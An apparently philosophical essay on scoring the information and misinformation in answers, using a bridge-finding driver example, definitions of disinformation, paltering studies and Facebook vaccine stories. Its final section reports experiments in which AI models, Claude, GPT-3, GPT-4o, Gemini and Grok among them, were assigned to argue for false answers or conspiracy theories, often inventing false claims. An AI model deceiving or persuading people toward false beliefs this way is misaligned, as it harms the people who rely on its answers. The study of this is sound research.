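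This reply works well when the person asking has a definite purpose, as a driver or a caterer does. It helps less with a question such as "What happened in the war?", where people may reasonably disagree about which facts an answer should cover and how much each should count. Two evaluators could then give the same answer very different scores without either making a mistake.

### Knowing the truth in advance

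To calculate these distances, we must know, or at least assume, the actual state of the system. Floridi acknowledges that his measure presupposes "localised omniscience" about the system. He doesn't consider this a defect, because he wants to know how much information a statement contains when we know whether it is true, not how much it might contain on average. He adds in a note that, in practice, people compare a measurement with other measurements they take to be correct, never with absolute reality.

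The requirement makes the score useless to the driver at the moment she needs it. If she could work out how close F was to the truth, she would already know which bridge was open and wouldn't have asked. The content measure doesn't have this drawback, since she can calculate it from the priors alone. An evaluator who looks back at last month's answers can score each one against the road authority's records, and the scores will be as reliable as those records.

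Someone who doesn't know the truth can still estimate a score by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose the driver is using the system that names the open bridge 85 per cent of the time, and it answers "A is open", so she gives A a probability of 0.85. If an answer scores 1 for naming the open bridge and 0 for naming a closed one, F has an expected score of 0.85. T would have had the same expected score if the system had answered "B is open" instead, yet F actually scores 0 and T scores 1. Expected scores may help her decide how far to trust the system in general, but she can't use them to identify which of its answers are wrong.

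De Araújo (2014), in *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity*, avoids the requirement by measuring statements against a database, which may itself be wrong. His example is a database in which both São Paulo and London have a street called Avenida Paulista. A statement's informativeness depends on how relevant it is and on how many insertions and deletions it would take to make it true in the database. No series of changes can make a contradiction true, and de Araújo gives it a complexity of zero. False statements can be informative. The statement that London has no Avenida Paulista would need at least one change to become true in his database, whereas the statement that London has one is already true there.

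This gives us a score we can calculate without knowing anything about London. But if the driver's database lists no bridge as open, adding either A or B to the list takes one insertion. F and T therefore have the same complexity, as they have the same content on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures.

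## Accounts on which a signal need only change probabilities

A driver can't check an answer about a bridge before she sets off, but she may know how often the system is right. On probabilistic accounts of information, this statistical connection between answers and facts is enough. An answer carries information about the bridge if it changes the probability that the bridge is open, even if the answer is wrong. These accounts don't share Dretske's requirement that the probability be 1.

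### A doorbell with nobody at the door

Scarantino and Piccinini propose that a signal carries natural information about an event only if

P(event | signal) > P(event | no signal).

Stegmann notes in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* that they state this only as a necessary condition but clearly intend it to be sufficient too.

Suppose a child rings a doorbell and runs away. Since visitors cause most rings, a visitor is much more probable when the bell rings than when it doesn't. So on these accounts the ring carries information about whether there is a visitor, even though nobody is there. Dretske could count working wiring among the channel conditions, but children who ring and run are an ordinary cause of ringing, and it would be strange to give them a probability of zero.

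Scarantino and Piccinini still hold that a signal carries information *that* a visitor is at the door only if a visitor is there, but they allow it to carry information *about* a visitor being there even when there is none. An ordinary doorbell carries only the information that a visitor is *probably* there, which is true even when a child rang it. Dretske himself wrote that information about something comes in degrees, while information that something is so is all or nothing. His disagreement with Scarantino and Piccinini is therefore smaller than it looks, at least for natural signs. As Stegmann points out, their view also does not allow false natural information, because the claim about probability is true whoever rang the bell.

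The main argument for the condition is that it helps to explain behaviour. Animals run from sounds that predators usually make, and sometimes they run from a harmless animal that makes the same sound. Stegmann describes experiments in which Robert Rescorla played tones to rats and gave them electric shocks. When a shock followed 40 per cent of the tones and never came without one, the rats learned to associate the two as strongly as they could. They learned almost as well when the figure was 20 per cent. But when the probability of a shock was 20 per cent with or without the tone, they hardly learned at all. The rats learned the association well only when the tone made a shock more probable.

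Stegmann, however, doubts that scientists mean this by "information". Researchers say that a vervet monkey's eagle alarm carries the information that an eagle is approaching. The alarm also makes it more probable that something with two eyes is approaching, but researchers don't give that as its content. Stegmann suggests that by "information" they mean whatever the call brings to mind in the monkeys that hear it. This is a good objection to Scarantino and Piccinini's claim that their account fits scientific usage, but changes in probability are still just as useful to the monkeys.

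### Measuring the change

Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015) develops the condition into a fuller theory, on which a signal carries information about an event if it raises or lowers the event's probability, relative to some background data. Suppose that every coin in a man's pocket happens to be silver. If your background data include this, hearing that a certain coin is in his pocket gives you information that it is silver. The connection is accidental, so you couldn't rely on it tomorrow, but Scarantino distinguishes carrying information from carrying it reliably.

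The amount of information that a signal carries about an event is

log₂[P(event | signal and background data) ÷ P(event | background data)].

This is positive if the signal raises the probability of the event, negative if it lowers it, and zero if the probability stays the same.

Dretske's formula can't distinguish these cases, because the uncertainty it subtracts is an average over all the possibilities. Suppose the driver knows she is using the system that names the open bridge 85 per cent of the time. After F ("A is open"), the formula gives 1.15 bits about A and 1.15 bits about C, although F makes A more probable and C less probable. On Scarantino's measure, F carries 1.77 bits about A and −2.32 bits about C.

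F raises the probability that bridge A is open from 0.25 to 0.85, and T ("B is open") would do the same for bridge B. So the theory treats the two answers alike, whichever bridge is open.

A signal can raise an event's probability tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3, and still leave the event unlikely. Scarantino therefore includes both the changes in probability and the final probabilities in a signal's content.

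### Millikan's objections

The philosopher Ruth Millikan once defended a similar theory but later gave it up. Scarantino replies to three of her objections.

One objection to these accounts is that some signs occur only once. Suzy's mitten on the path to the side door is a sign that she is home from school, even if she has never dropped a mitten there before. If probabilities are frequencies in a long series of cases, the mitten can't raise the probability that she is home, because there is no such series. Scarantino replies that probabilities needn't be frequencies. He treats them as the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, or as the degree of belief that a rational person with that evidence would have. The mitten makes it more reasonable to believe that Suzy is home.

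Millikan also objects that the strength of a correlation depends on which cases we count. Some bacteria in the northern hemisphere find water with little oxygen by following the earth's magnetic field north and downwards. In the southern hemisphere, the same direction leads up towards the surface. So how well "north" indicates low oxygen depends on whether we count northern bacteria or those in the whole ocean. She proposes counting the cases that the animal or its species has sampled. Scarantino accepts this and extends it to all kinds of background data.

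This reply seems right, but it gives up an idea Dretske cared about, that information exists in the world independently of anyone who might use it. Scarantino says a signal can be objectively informative for a receiver with certain background data, just as a tree can be objectively climbable for a squirrel.

Millikan's remaining objection is that if flu caused Johnny's fever, the fever is not a sign of measles, however often fever and measles go together. Scarantino replies with an example in which a patient's measles and flu each have a probability of 0.1. A fever raises the probability of measles to 0.99 but that of flu only to 0.1001 (a patient can have both). If the patient has only flu, Millikan's account makes the fever a sign of flu and not of measles. But nobody could have learned from the fever that the patient had flu, and any sensible doctor would have suspected measles.

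He makes the same point about a rat that hears a bell. A shock nearly always follows, but once in a thousand trials the rat gets sugar pellets instead. On Millikan's account, the bell in that trial is a sign of sugar, yet the rat freezes. This seems a strong reply if we want to explain what receivers do, since the rat can't respond to an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Someone who wants to know what the bell was connected with on that trial could still side with Millikan.

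### Skyrms: content as a list of changes

Brian Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010) studies how signals acquire meaning among senders and receivers, which may be people, monkeys or bacteria. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) explains that Skyrms takes the content of a signal to be the list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the possible states. Skyrms measures each change with the same logarithm Scarantino uses.

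For a driver who knows the system's record, the two answers make these changes:

| Bridge | Before | After T | Change (bits) | After F | Change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.05 | −2.32 | 0.85 | +1.77 |
| B (open) | 0.25 | 0.85 | +1.77 | 0.05 | −2.32 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.05 | −2.32 | 0.05 | −2.32 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.05 | −2.32 | 0.05 | −2.32 |

Skyrms calculates the total information in a signal by averaging its changes, weighting each by the state's probability after the signal. For F, the total is 0.85 × 1.77 − 3 × 0.05 × 2.32 = 1.15 bits, and it is the same for T.

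Skyrms also counts changes to the probabilities of what the receiver will do. Suppose the driver always goes to the bridge that the system names. Before the system answers, the probability that she will go to A is 0.25, because the four answers are equally probable. After F, the probability is 1, a change of 2 bits.

Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver has little use for a list of changes. To decide where to drive, she needs to know how probable it now is that each bridge is open, and once she knows that, the size of the change doesn't help her. She has even less use for being told the probabilities of her own actions. Godfrey-Smith thinks the content of a simple signal is more like an instruction, such as "Go to A". But he sees no need to choose a single list as *the* content, since a signal can stand in many relations to the world.

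It is also unclear how a signal could be false on Skyrms's account. He treats a proposition as a special kind of content, which a signal has when it reduces the probability of some states to zero. F rules out no bridge, so at most it would mean "A, B, C or D is open", which is true. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch argues that the account therefore can't accommodate misrepresentation, and proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. At that equilibrium, F would mean that A is open, so today it is false.

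The blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* illustrates the same problem with someone who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four-fifths of the time and at a tree otherwise. A child could conclude that the speaker sometimes lies, or that "dog" means something that is probably a dog but might be a tree. The problem is serious for bacterial signals, which have no other source of meaning, but matters less for F, because English already determines what F means.

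### Misinformation and deception

Skyrms defines misinformation by its effect on probabilities, whereas some philosophers use the word for false semantic content. Fallis and Lewis quote his definition in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Deception in this sense doesn't require intent, so a butterfly whose markings mislead birds can be a deceiver.

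F is misinformation by this definition, since it lowers the probability of B and raises that of A. But V ("A, B or C is open") is also misinformation, because if the driver accepts it, the probabilities of A, B and C all rise from 1/4 to 1/3, and A and C are shut. Yet V is true, and it only rules out the fourth bridge, which is also shut.

Fallis and Lewis make this objection with a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so the probabilities of the other two rise from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, although you have only learned where the ball isn't. The definition also gives odd results for sequences of evidence. Suppose the first of three states is the actual one, and one piece of evidence changes the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A second piece changes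 them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each step raises the probability of some false state, so each counts as misleading, but together they raise the probability of the truth and lower the probabilities of both false states.

The objection matters because Skyrms uses the definition to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible. Fallis and Lewis illustrate one of Skyrms's games with animals whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. The first two types send the same signal, which amounts to "I am terrestrial or amphibious", and the male responds by mating on the beach. The female then gets a payoff of 10 and the male gets 8. If he knew her exact type, he would choose dry land or water, and she would get 2 and he would get 10. Skyrms counts the signal as a deceptive half-truth. But as Godfrey-Smith puts it, "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth", and the female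 has only told the male less than she knows.

These critics disagree about whether a firefly signal is deceptive. Females of one species imitate the mating signal of another, then eat the males that respond. In the long run, the signal raises the probabilities of a mate and of a predator without changing their ratio. Fallis and Lewis conclude that it is sneaky but no longer misleading, and therefore not deceptive. Godfrey-Smith still calls it deceptive, because males would stop responding if too many of the signals came from predators. His test seems better here, since the predator succeeds only because most of these signals lead to a mate. Similarly, the driver wouldn't believe F if the system were not usually right.

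Fallis and Lewis propose to repair the definition by counting a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They don't commit to a particular measure of accuracy. One candidate is the logarithmic rule, under which a signal is misleading if and only if it lowers the probability of the actual state.

### Truth gain

This rule leads to a simple score for an answer's effect on a hearer. The truth gain of an answer is

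log₂(probability she gives the actual state after the answer ÷ probability she gave it before).

Truth gain is the change in Skyrms's list for the bridge that is actually open, B. T has a truth gain of log₂(0.85/0.25) = +1.77 bits. F has a truth gain of log₂(0.05/0.25) = −2.32 bits, because it lowers the probability that B is open. The 1.77 bits that F carries about A don't count, because A is shut.

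We can also describe truth gain as a reduction in distance from the truth. Godfrey-Smith suggests measuring the distance between a signal's content and the actual state as −log₂ of that state's probability given the signal. The driver starts 2 bits from the truth. T reduces this distance to 0.23 bits, and F increases it to 4.32 bits.

The system gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time, so its average truth gain is 0.85 × 1.77 − 0.15 × 2.32 = +1.15 bits. This equals the amount of information it transmits per answer according to communication theory. A system can therefore help its users on average even though some of its answers harm them, and only a score that can be negative will record that harm.

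Lu (2016), in *Semantic Information Measure with Two Types of Probability for Falsification and Confirmation*, defends negative information. Lu thinks Shannon never used the formula for single messages because, unlike Shannon's averages, it can give negative values. But he considers negative values meaningful for statements, "because if we believe lies or wrong predictions, the information will be negative". The score is the same whether the speaker lied or made a mistake.

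The loss has no limit. If the driver had trusted F completely, she would have given B a probability of 0, and her truth gain would have been minus infinity. In Lu's theory, a single counterexample likewise gives a wholly trusted generalisation an average of minus infinity, which he avoids by allowing for some disbelief. An infinite loss seems less strange as a score for beliefs than as a measure of the harm done by a wasted trip to a closed bridge, because someone who gives the truth a probability of zero can't recover it by updating on later evidence in the usual way.

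Truth gain also doesn't depend on how a hearer divides her probability among the false states. Suppose an answer leaves her with 0.74 for A, 0.26 for B and nothing for C or D. Her truth gain is +0.06 bits, but she will now drive to A. The Brier rule, another measure of accuracy that Fallis and Lewis mention, adds up the squared errors for all four bridges. By that rule her error grows from 0.75 to 1.10, so the answer has made her beliefs less accurate.

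### When trust is misplaced

So far the driver's trust has matched the system's record. Suppose instead that the system always names one of the three closed bridges, each with equal probability, while she still believes that it is right 85 per cent of the time. Whatever it answers, she gives the open bridge a probability of 0.05, so every answer has a truth gain of −2.32 bits, which is also the average.

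If she knew the real record, the same answers would help her. She would rule out whichever bridge the system named and give each of the others a probability of 1/3, which would be a truth gain of 0.42 bits.

Whether F carries positive information about A now depends on which probabilities we use. Given F, the probability that A is open falls to zero if we use the real frequencies, but rises to 0.85 if we use the driver's beliefs. Scarantino's theory can give either result because the background data needn't be known to anyone. We can include the real record or the driver's mistaken belief about it. He recommends using the data available to actual receivers to explain their behaviour.

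Skyrms's models mostly avoid the problem. Fallis and Lewis read his probabilities as those "from the standpoint of the receiver", and their own examples assume that the receiver responds as well as possible to the sender's actual strategy, as if he knew it. Evolution or long experience could produce such responses. When a receiver's probabilities match the real frequencies, his average truth gain can't be negative. But a driver who has used a new system only twice has had little chance to learn how reliable it is.

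Lu calculates the gain or loss from each outcome using the probabilities that a prediction implies, then averages these gains and losses using the real frequencies of the outcomes. He shows that this average is the difference between two quantities. For the driver, it is what she would gain on average if her beliefs matched the real frequencies, minus what she loses because they don't.

Suppose the system is right half the time, with its errors spread equally over the other bridges, and she still trusts it as if it were right 85 per cent of the time. If she trusted it at 50 per cent, she would gain an average of 0.21 bits per answer. Her overconfidence lowers that by 0.49 bits, to an average loss of 0.28. At 85 per cent trust, she loses on average whenever the system is right less than about 57 per cent of the time.

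Yet if she drives to whichever bridge the system names, she will find it open half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if she guesses. So a negative average truth gain means that her beliefs about the bridges have become less accurate, by the logarithmic rule, than if she had never asked, not that she would have made better trips without the system.

The real frequencies are the right ones for an engineer who wants to know how much the answers could convey to someone who understood the system. To find out how the answers affected this driver, we need to know how probable she thought it was, before and after each answer, that the bridge was open. Those probabilities aren't in the system's record, so somebody would have to ask her or infer them from what she does.

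## Misleading truths and harmless falsehoods

A driver can end up further from the truth without hearing anything false. Suppose she asks which bridge is open and gets the true answer M ("The toll booth at A is staffed today"). She thinks a booth is staffed nine days in ten if its bridge is open and one day in ten if the bridge is closed. Her probability for A rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and her probability for each of the others falls to 0.083. Since B is the open bridge, M has a truth gain of −1.58 bits. The false answer F ("A is open") has a lower truth gain, −2.32 bits, but she will drive to A after either answer.

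Her mistake is about toll booths. A local driver might know that staff sit in these booths only when a bridge is closed, to turn cars back. When he hears M, he rules out A and gives each of the other bridges a probability of 1/3, which is a truth gain of 0.42 bits. So whether M misleads depends partly on the hearer, although its truth depends only on the booth.

Hearers whose probabilities match the real frequencies can't lose on average, so a speaker can systematically mislead people with true statements only if those people are wrong about when he would make those statements.

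### Two separate distinctions

An answer can be true or false, and it can mislead the driver or not. All four combinations occur:

| | Doesn't mislead the driver | Misleads the driver |
|---|---|---|
| True | T: "B is open." | M: "The toll booth at A is staffed today." |
| False | "B is open, ten kilometres from here." (It is 9.7 kilometres away.) | F: "A is open." |

The rounded distance is strictly false, but a driver who hears it will correctly expect B to be about ten kilometres away. Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, gives the example of road maps, which are always inaccurate because roads drawn to scale would be too small to see. A hearer can also correct a falsehood. If the system lists B's closing time as 6 p.m., and she knows that the system is still using summer time in winter, she can work out that B closes at 5 p.m.

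M misleads partly because it comes as an answer. She asked which bridge is open, so she assumes that a remark about the booth at A is relevant to her question. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests in this way without stating it. If she had overheard M in a conversation about toll collectors' working hours, she might not have concluded anything about which bridge is open.

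People can deliberately use implicatures to mislead. Pursuers who didn't recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, and he truthfully replied, "Not far away." Fallis also mentions a television advertisement that compared Black Flag Roach Killer with a rival brand. It showed nothing literally false, but the advertisers had used roaches resistant to the rival's type of poison.

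### Definitions of misinformation and disinformation

In 2011, Floridi defined disinformation as misinformation that someone purposefully conveys to mislead the receiver into believing that it is information. He takes misinformation to be false, so by his definition disinformation must be false too. He had earlier required only that the source know the content to be false. Fallis objects that this would count jokes, sarcasm and road maps as disinformation.

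Fallis defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading someone. It doesn't have to be false. It can get this function because its source intends it to mislead, as with most lies, or because its source systematically benefits when it misleads people. For example, some birds and squirrels give false alarm calls and then eat the food that other animals leave behind, though they presumably don't know they are deceiving anyone. Similarly, website owners can attract readers with conspiracy theories that the owners sincerely believe. Fallis adapts the idea that the source benefits from Skyrms's definition of deception, but drops the requirement that the receiver be made worse off.

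The second route matters for AI systems because it doesn't require them to have intentions. Suppose a company owns a café beside bridge A and keeps whichever version of its system brings in the most customers, without asking why. If the version it keeps often gives M to drivers who want an open bridge, M has acquired the function of misleading them, even though nobody planned it.

For Søe, both misinformation and disinformation must mislead, and only intention separates them. The three accounts classify three test cases as follows.

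| Answer | Floridi | Fallis | Søe |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, from a clerk who wants to send the driver to A | Information | Disinformation | Disinformation |
| T, from a clerk who wrongly thinks he is lying | Information | Information, but not disinformation | Neither misinformation nor disinformation |
| F, from a clerk who has misread a list | Misinformation | Information, but not disinformation | Misinformation |

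Fallis describes a lie that happens to be true. You want to mislead the police about where your friend is. You think he is staying with his cousins, so you say he is hiding in the cemetery, and without your knowledge he is. Fetzer treats disinformation as more or less on a par with lying, so he would have to count your statement as disinformation, although it sends the police to the right place. It seems better to exclude it.

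The driver who hears T from the would-be liar acquires one false belief, that the clerk thinks B is open. But she asked about bridges, not about the clerk. An answer can mislead on one question and not on another, so any classification of answers as misleading has to specify the question.

The accounts in the table also agree that an honest mistake isn't disinformation. The *Chicago Tribune* misled its readers by accident when it reported "Dewey Defeats Truman". Simion's account in *Knowledge and disinformation* is broader because it defines disinformation as content with a disposition to generate ignorance in normal conditions. The definition doesn't mention the speaker's intentions, so F would seem to count even if it came from an honest clerk. This goes beyond the word's ordinary meaning, but it might suit an evaluator who can't find out why a system gave an answer. Rambod, Samadi and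 Eslami (2026) try to combine Simion's approach with Fallis's.

The accounts in the table disagree mainly about M. If the clerk means no harm and nobody benefits, Søe would call M misinformation and Fallis would call it accidentally misleading. Floridi has to call it information whatever the clerk's motives, because the booth is staffed.

### True disinformation and the truth requirement

Søe thinks this leaves Floridi with a dilemma. In her example, a police officer asks a bank robber whether he knows where the robber is. The robber truthfully answers, "He is not far away," and the officer passes this on to a colleague in good faith. By Søe's definitions, the robber has given true disinformation and the officer has given true misinformation. Floridi can deny that true disinformation and misinformation are possible, which would contradict most of the literature on lying and misleading. Or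 he can accept that his concept of information includes the true kind but excludes the false kind. Søe considers this second option incoherent because both kinds are equally misleading.

The charge of incoherence seems too strong. Floridi could reply that the robber's sentence is information, while what he implied, that he is not the robber, is misinformation. Likewise, M would be information, and the suggestion that A is open would be misinformation, just as F is. *Information Hazards as Activity and Content* draws a related distinction between misinformation as content and misinformation as an activity. But Floridi would then have to concede that a true sentence can give someone a false belief, so a driver could receive only sentences that meet his definition and still go to the wrong bridge every time.

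Floridi could add the condition that information must not mislead. Søe objects that the definition would then be too narrow, because it would still exclude false statements that convey a truth. Suppose a man standing beside a flooded bridge sarcastically tells the driver, "Oh yes, A is wide open." She learns that A is shut, but on the amended definition his statement gave her no information.

Unlike Floridi's definition, the extra condition would also make information depend on who receives it. M would be information for the local driver but not for the visitor. Fallis faces the same issue with disinformation, since a forged letter may fool Dr Watson but not Sherlock Holmes. He suggests that anyone who wants one answer for all recipients could ask whether the content would mislead a reasonable person, as the US Federal Trade Commission does with advertising. Regulators could use that rule,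 but it wouldn't determine whether a particular driver was misled.

### Deceiving a seller with true statements

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which true statements deceived people about as well as lies did. Paltering is the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Eighty students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer secretly working with the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for residential development but more than $60 million for commercial development, and sellers earned a larger bonus for a higher price.

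The researchers prompted every seller to ask whether the buyer planned to use the land commercially. All the buyers planned to. Some admitted it, and others falsely said they planned a residential development. The rest avoided stating a plan by making true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

Right after the negotiation, 92 per cent of the sellers who had heard the truth believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8 per cent of those who had heard the misleading truth and 3 per cent of those who had heard the lie. On average, sellers were willing to accept $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the misleading truth and $45.2 million after the lie. The differences between the misleading truth and the lie were not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 30 sellers, so the experiment could easily have missed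 a modest difference.

The experiment doesn't show how much the misleading truth changed the sellers' minds. They already knew that the buyer ran a residential development firm, so many of them may have expected residential plans anyway. To measure the answer's effect, the researchers would have needed another group whose buyers gave no answer. Still, nearly all of these sellers failed to learn what they wanted to know, even though they asked the right question and got a true reply.

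The researchers then revealed the buyers' real plans and asked the sellers to rate the buyers' honesty from 1 to 7. Buyers who had told the truth got 6.0, those who had used misleading truths got 3.0 and those who had lied got 2.3. The sellers resented misleading truths nearly as much as lies. This matters for the example of Dretske's traveller, whose complaint about false directions was supposed to show that information must be true. If such complaints are evidence of what "information" means, they suggest that it must not mislead, which is a different requirement from truth.

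People also seem more willing to mislead with truths than with lies. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. They could admit this to a buyer and have a 30 per cent chance of a sale, or mislead him. Some were given a lie as the misleading option, with an 80 per cent chance of a sale, and 55 per cent of them chose it. Others were given a true remark about how well the car had started the previous week. Although this raised the chance to only 60 per cent, 71 per cent of them chose it. In a survey of 184 executives, 52 per cent said they misled people with true statements in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 21 per cent who said they told outright lies.

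One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced allegations, which she denies, of falsifying data in other work. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four authors say she was involved in collecting data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The two experiments therefore seem safer to rely on than the survey.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

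Misleading truths can also reach far more people than falsehoods do. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how vaccine stories on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that still encouraged doubts about vaccines.

According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, the researchers first surveyed thousands of people to find out how the headlines of 130 stories affected their intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on features such as plausibility. The researchers then used these results to predict the effects of 13,206 links from the first three months of 2021. They defined a link's impact as its exposure combined with its persuasive influence, so they weighted each predicted effect by the link's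 number of views.

Flagged links were more persuasive per view, but people rarely saw them. They received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, or 0.3 per cent. Across Facebook's 233 million US users, they lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. This is about what we would expect, since flagged links averaged 0.037 views per user, and false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions by 1.5 points among people who saw them. Unflagged sceptical links lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much.

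A single *Chicago Tribune* story was viewed more than six times as often as all the flagged links combined. It reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine and that the authorities were investigating why. The headline doesn't state that the vaccine killed him, but many readers probably concluded that it did, much as the driver concluded from M that A was open. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* reports that the best predictor of a story's negative effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. CIDRAP adds that such stories lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated whether or not their headlines were true.

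The ratio of 46 is only an indirect comparison of truths with falsehoods, because fact-checkers can't examine everything and some unflagged links may have been false. The estimate also extends results for 130 headlines to a hundred times as many links, and it concerns people's stated intentions to get vaccinated, not how many did. But the ratio is so large because of the difference in how often the links were viewed, and moderate errors in the predicted effects wouldn't change which group had the larger total effect.

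A bigger difficulty is that a change in intention doesn't necessarily show a false belief. Someone who had never considered that a vaccine could have serious side effects might become slightly more cautious after reading about the doctor, and end up with a more accurate view of the risk. Someone else might decide that the vaccine was likely to kill her. Both would lower the average intention to get vaccinated, but only the second reader would have been misled.

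## Experiments on how far false AI answers move people

The vaccine stories on Facebook differed in many ways besides their truth, so we can't use them to learn whether a false answer moves people as far as a true one would have. To find out, researchers have to assign true and false answers at random. The driver would be an ideal participant, because she thinks T ("B is open") and F ("A is open") equally likely before she asks. But people usually have some idea of the right answer, so a true answer can't change their minds as much as a false one can.

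### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 888 people online to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Of these people, 180 worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either another participant, who earned money for persuading them, or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

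People chose the right answer 82.4 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 44.9 per cent of the time when Claude argued for that instead. They already favoured right answers without Claude, choosing them 70.2 per cent of the time when working alone. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

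Claude's false advice changed people's accuracy by slightly more percentage points than its true advice did, though the difference is small enough to be chance. But true advice could have raised accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while false advice could have lowered it by up to 70.2. Relative to these limits, true advice had the larger effect. It removed 41 per cent of the errors people would otherwise have made, while false advice removed 22 per cent of the correct answers.

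Odds seem to be the fairest way to compare the effects of true and false advice, because evidence for a claim multiplies its odds by some number and equally strong evidence against it divides them by the same number. The odds of a right answer were about 2.4 to 1 for people working alone, 4.7 to 1 after true advice and 1.2 to 1 after false advice. True advice roughly doubled the odds, and false advice roughly halved them.

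The researchers ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, using questions about finance and conspiracy theories instead of forecasts. People working alone were right 75.3 per cent of the time. True advice raised this by 8.3 percentage points and false advice lowered it by 17.5. Here false advice had the larger effect even when measured in odds. It divided the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, while true advice multiplied them by 1.7. Liu and colleagues warn that their questions left less room for improvement than for harm, and suggest using questions that people get right about half the time.

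### Reasons for believing a false headline

The same problem affects a more striking claim, that deceptive explanations persuade people better than honest ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of this feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

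A deceptive label raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered ratings of true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised ratings of false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered ratings of true ones by a further 0.72. This suggests that giving reasons makes a false answer more persuasive. The driver would probably trust F more if the system added that repairs at A had finished that morning.

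The comparison with honest explanations is weaker evidence. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones for true headlines and 0.29 more for false ones, but the researchers measured the size of the change regardless of direction. Someone who correctly gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. The researchers also hadn't registered this comparison in advance, and they had chosen one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines from a larger set written by GPT-3.

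One of the paper's examples has its labels reversed. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that flight recorders are bright orange, as deceptive. This was a trivia statement, so the error doesn't affect the results for headlines.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues dealt with the problem of prior beliefs by choosing people who were unsure. To take part in one of the four experiments, people had to name a conspiracy theory and rate its likelihood of being true between 25 and 75 out of 100. The 3,996 Americans who took part then had a text conversation with an AI system that argued either for or against the theory, and rated it again. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent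 as true.

The researchers told the models that they could invent evidence for either side, except in the third row of the table, where they told GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to use only accurate arguments. The last column gives the share of factual claims in the model's arguments for a theory that an automated fact-checker rated as false.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
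|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, with 1,092 and 814 participants, neither side had a detectable advantage. The margins of error rule out an average difference of more than about 4 points in either direction. Among the 1,272 people who tried the newer models, neither side had a consistent advantage either. Claude did somewhat better arguing for the theories, and Gemini did better arguing against them. A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, was told to promote the theories but mostly argued against them, which lowered belief by 14 points.

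In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for one moved only 7 per cent that far, a difference the averages don't show. The false arguments for a theory more often produced small changes. Someone unsure about a theory might come away thinking it had some truth to it, without becoming a firm believer.

These experiments come closest to the driver's situation, but they compare arguments for mostly false conclusions with arguments for mostly true ones, rather than false statements with true ones. The side arguing against the theories could also lie, and 11.8 per cent of its claims in the first experiment were false. The conclusions differ in kind too, because one side always argued that a conspiracy existed and the other denied it. In the quiz, by contrast, persuaders argued for both right and wrong answers to the same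 questions.

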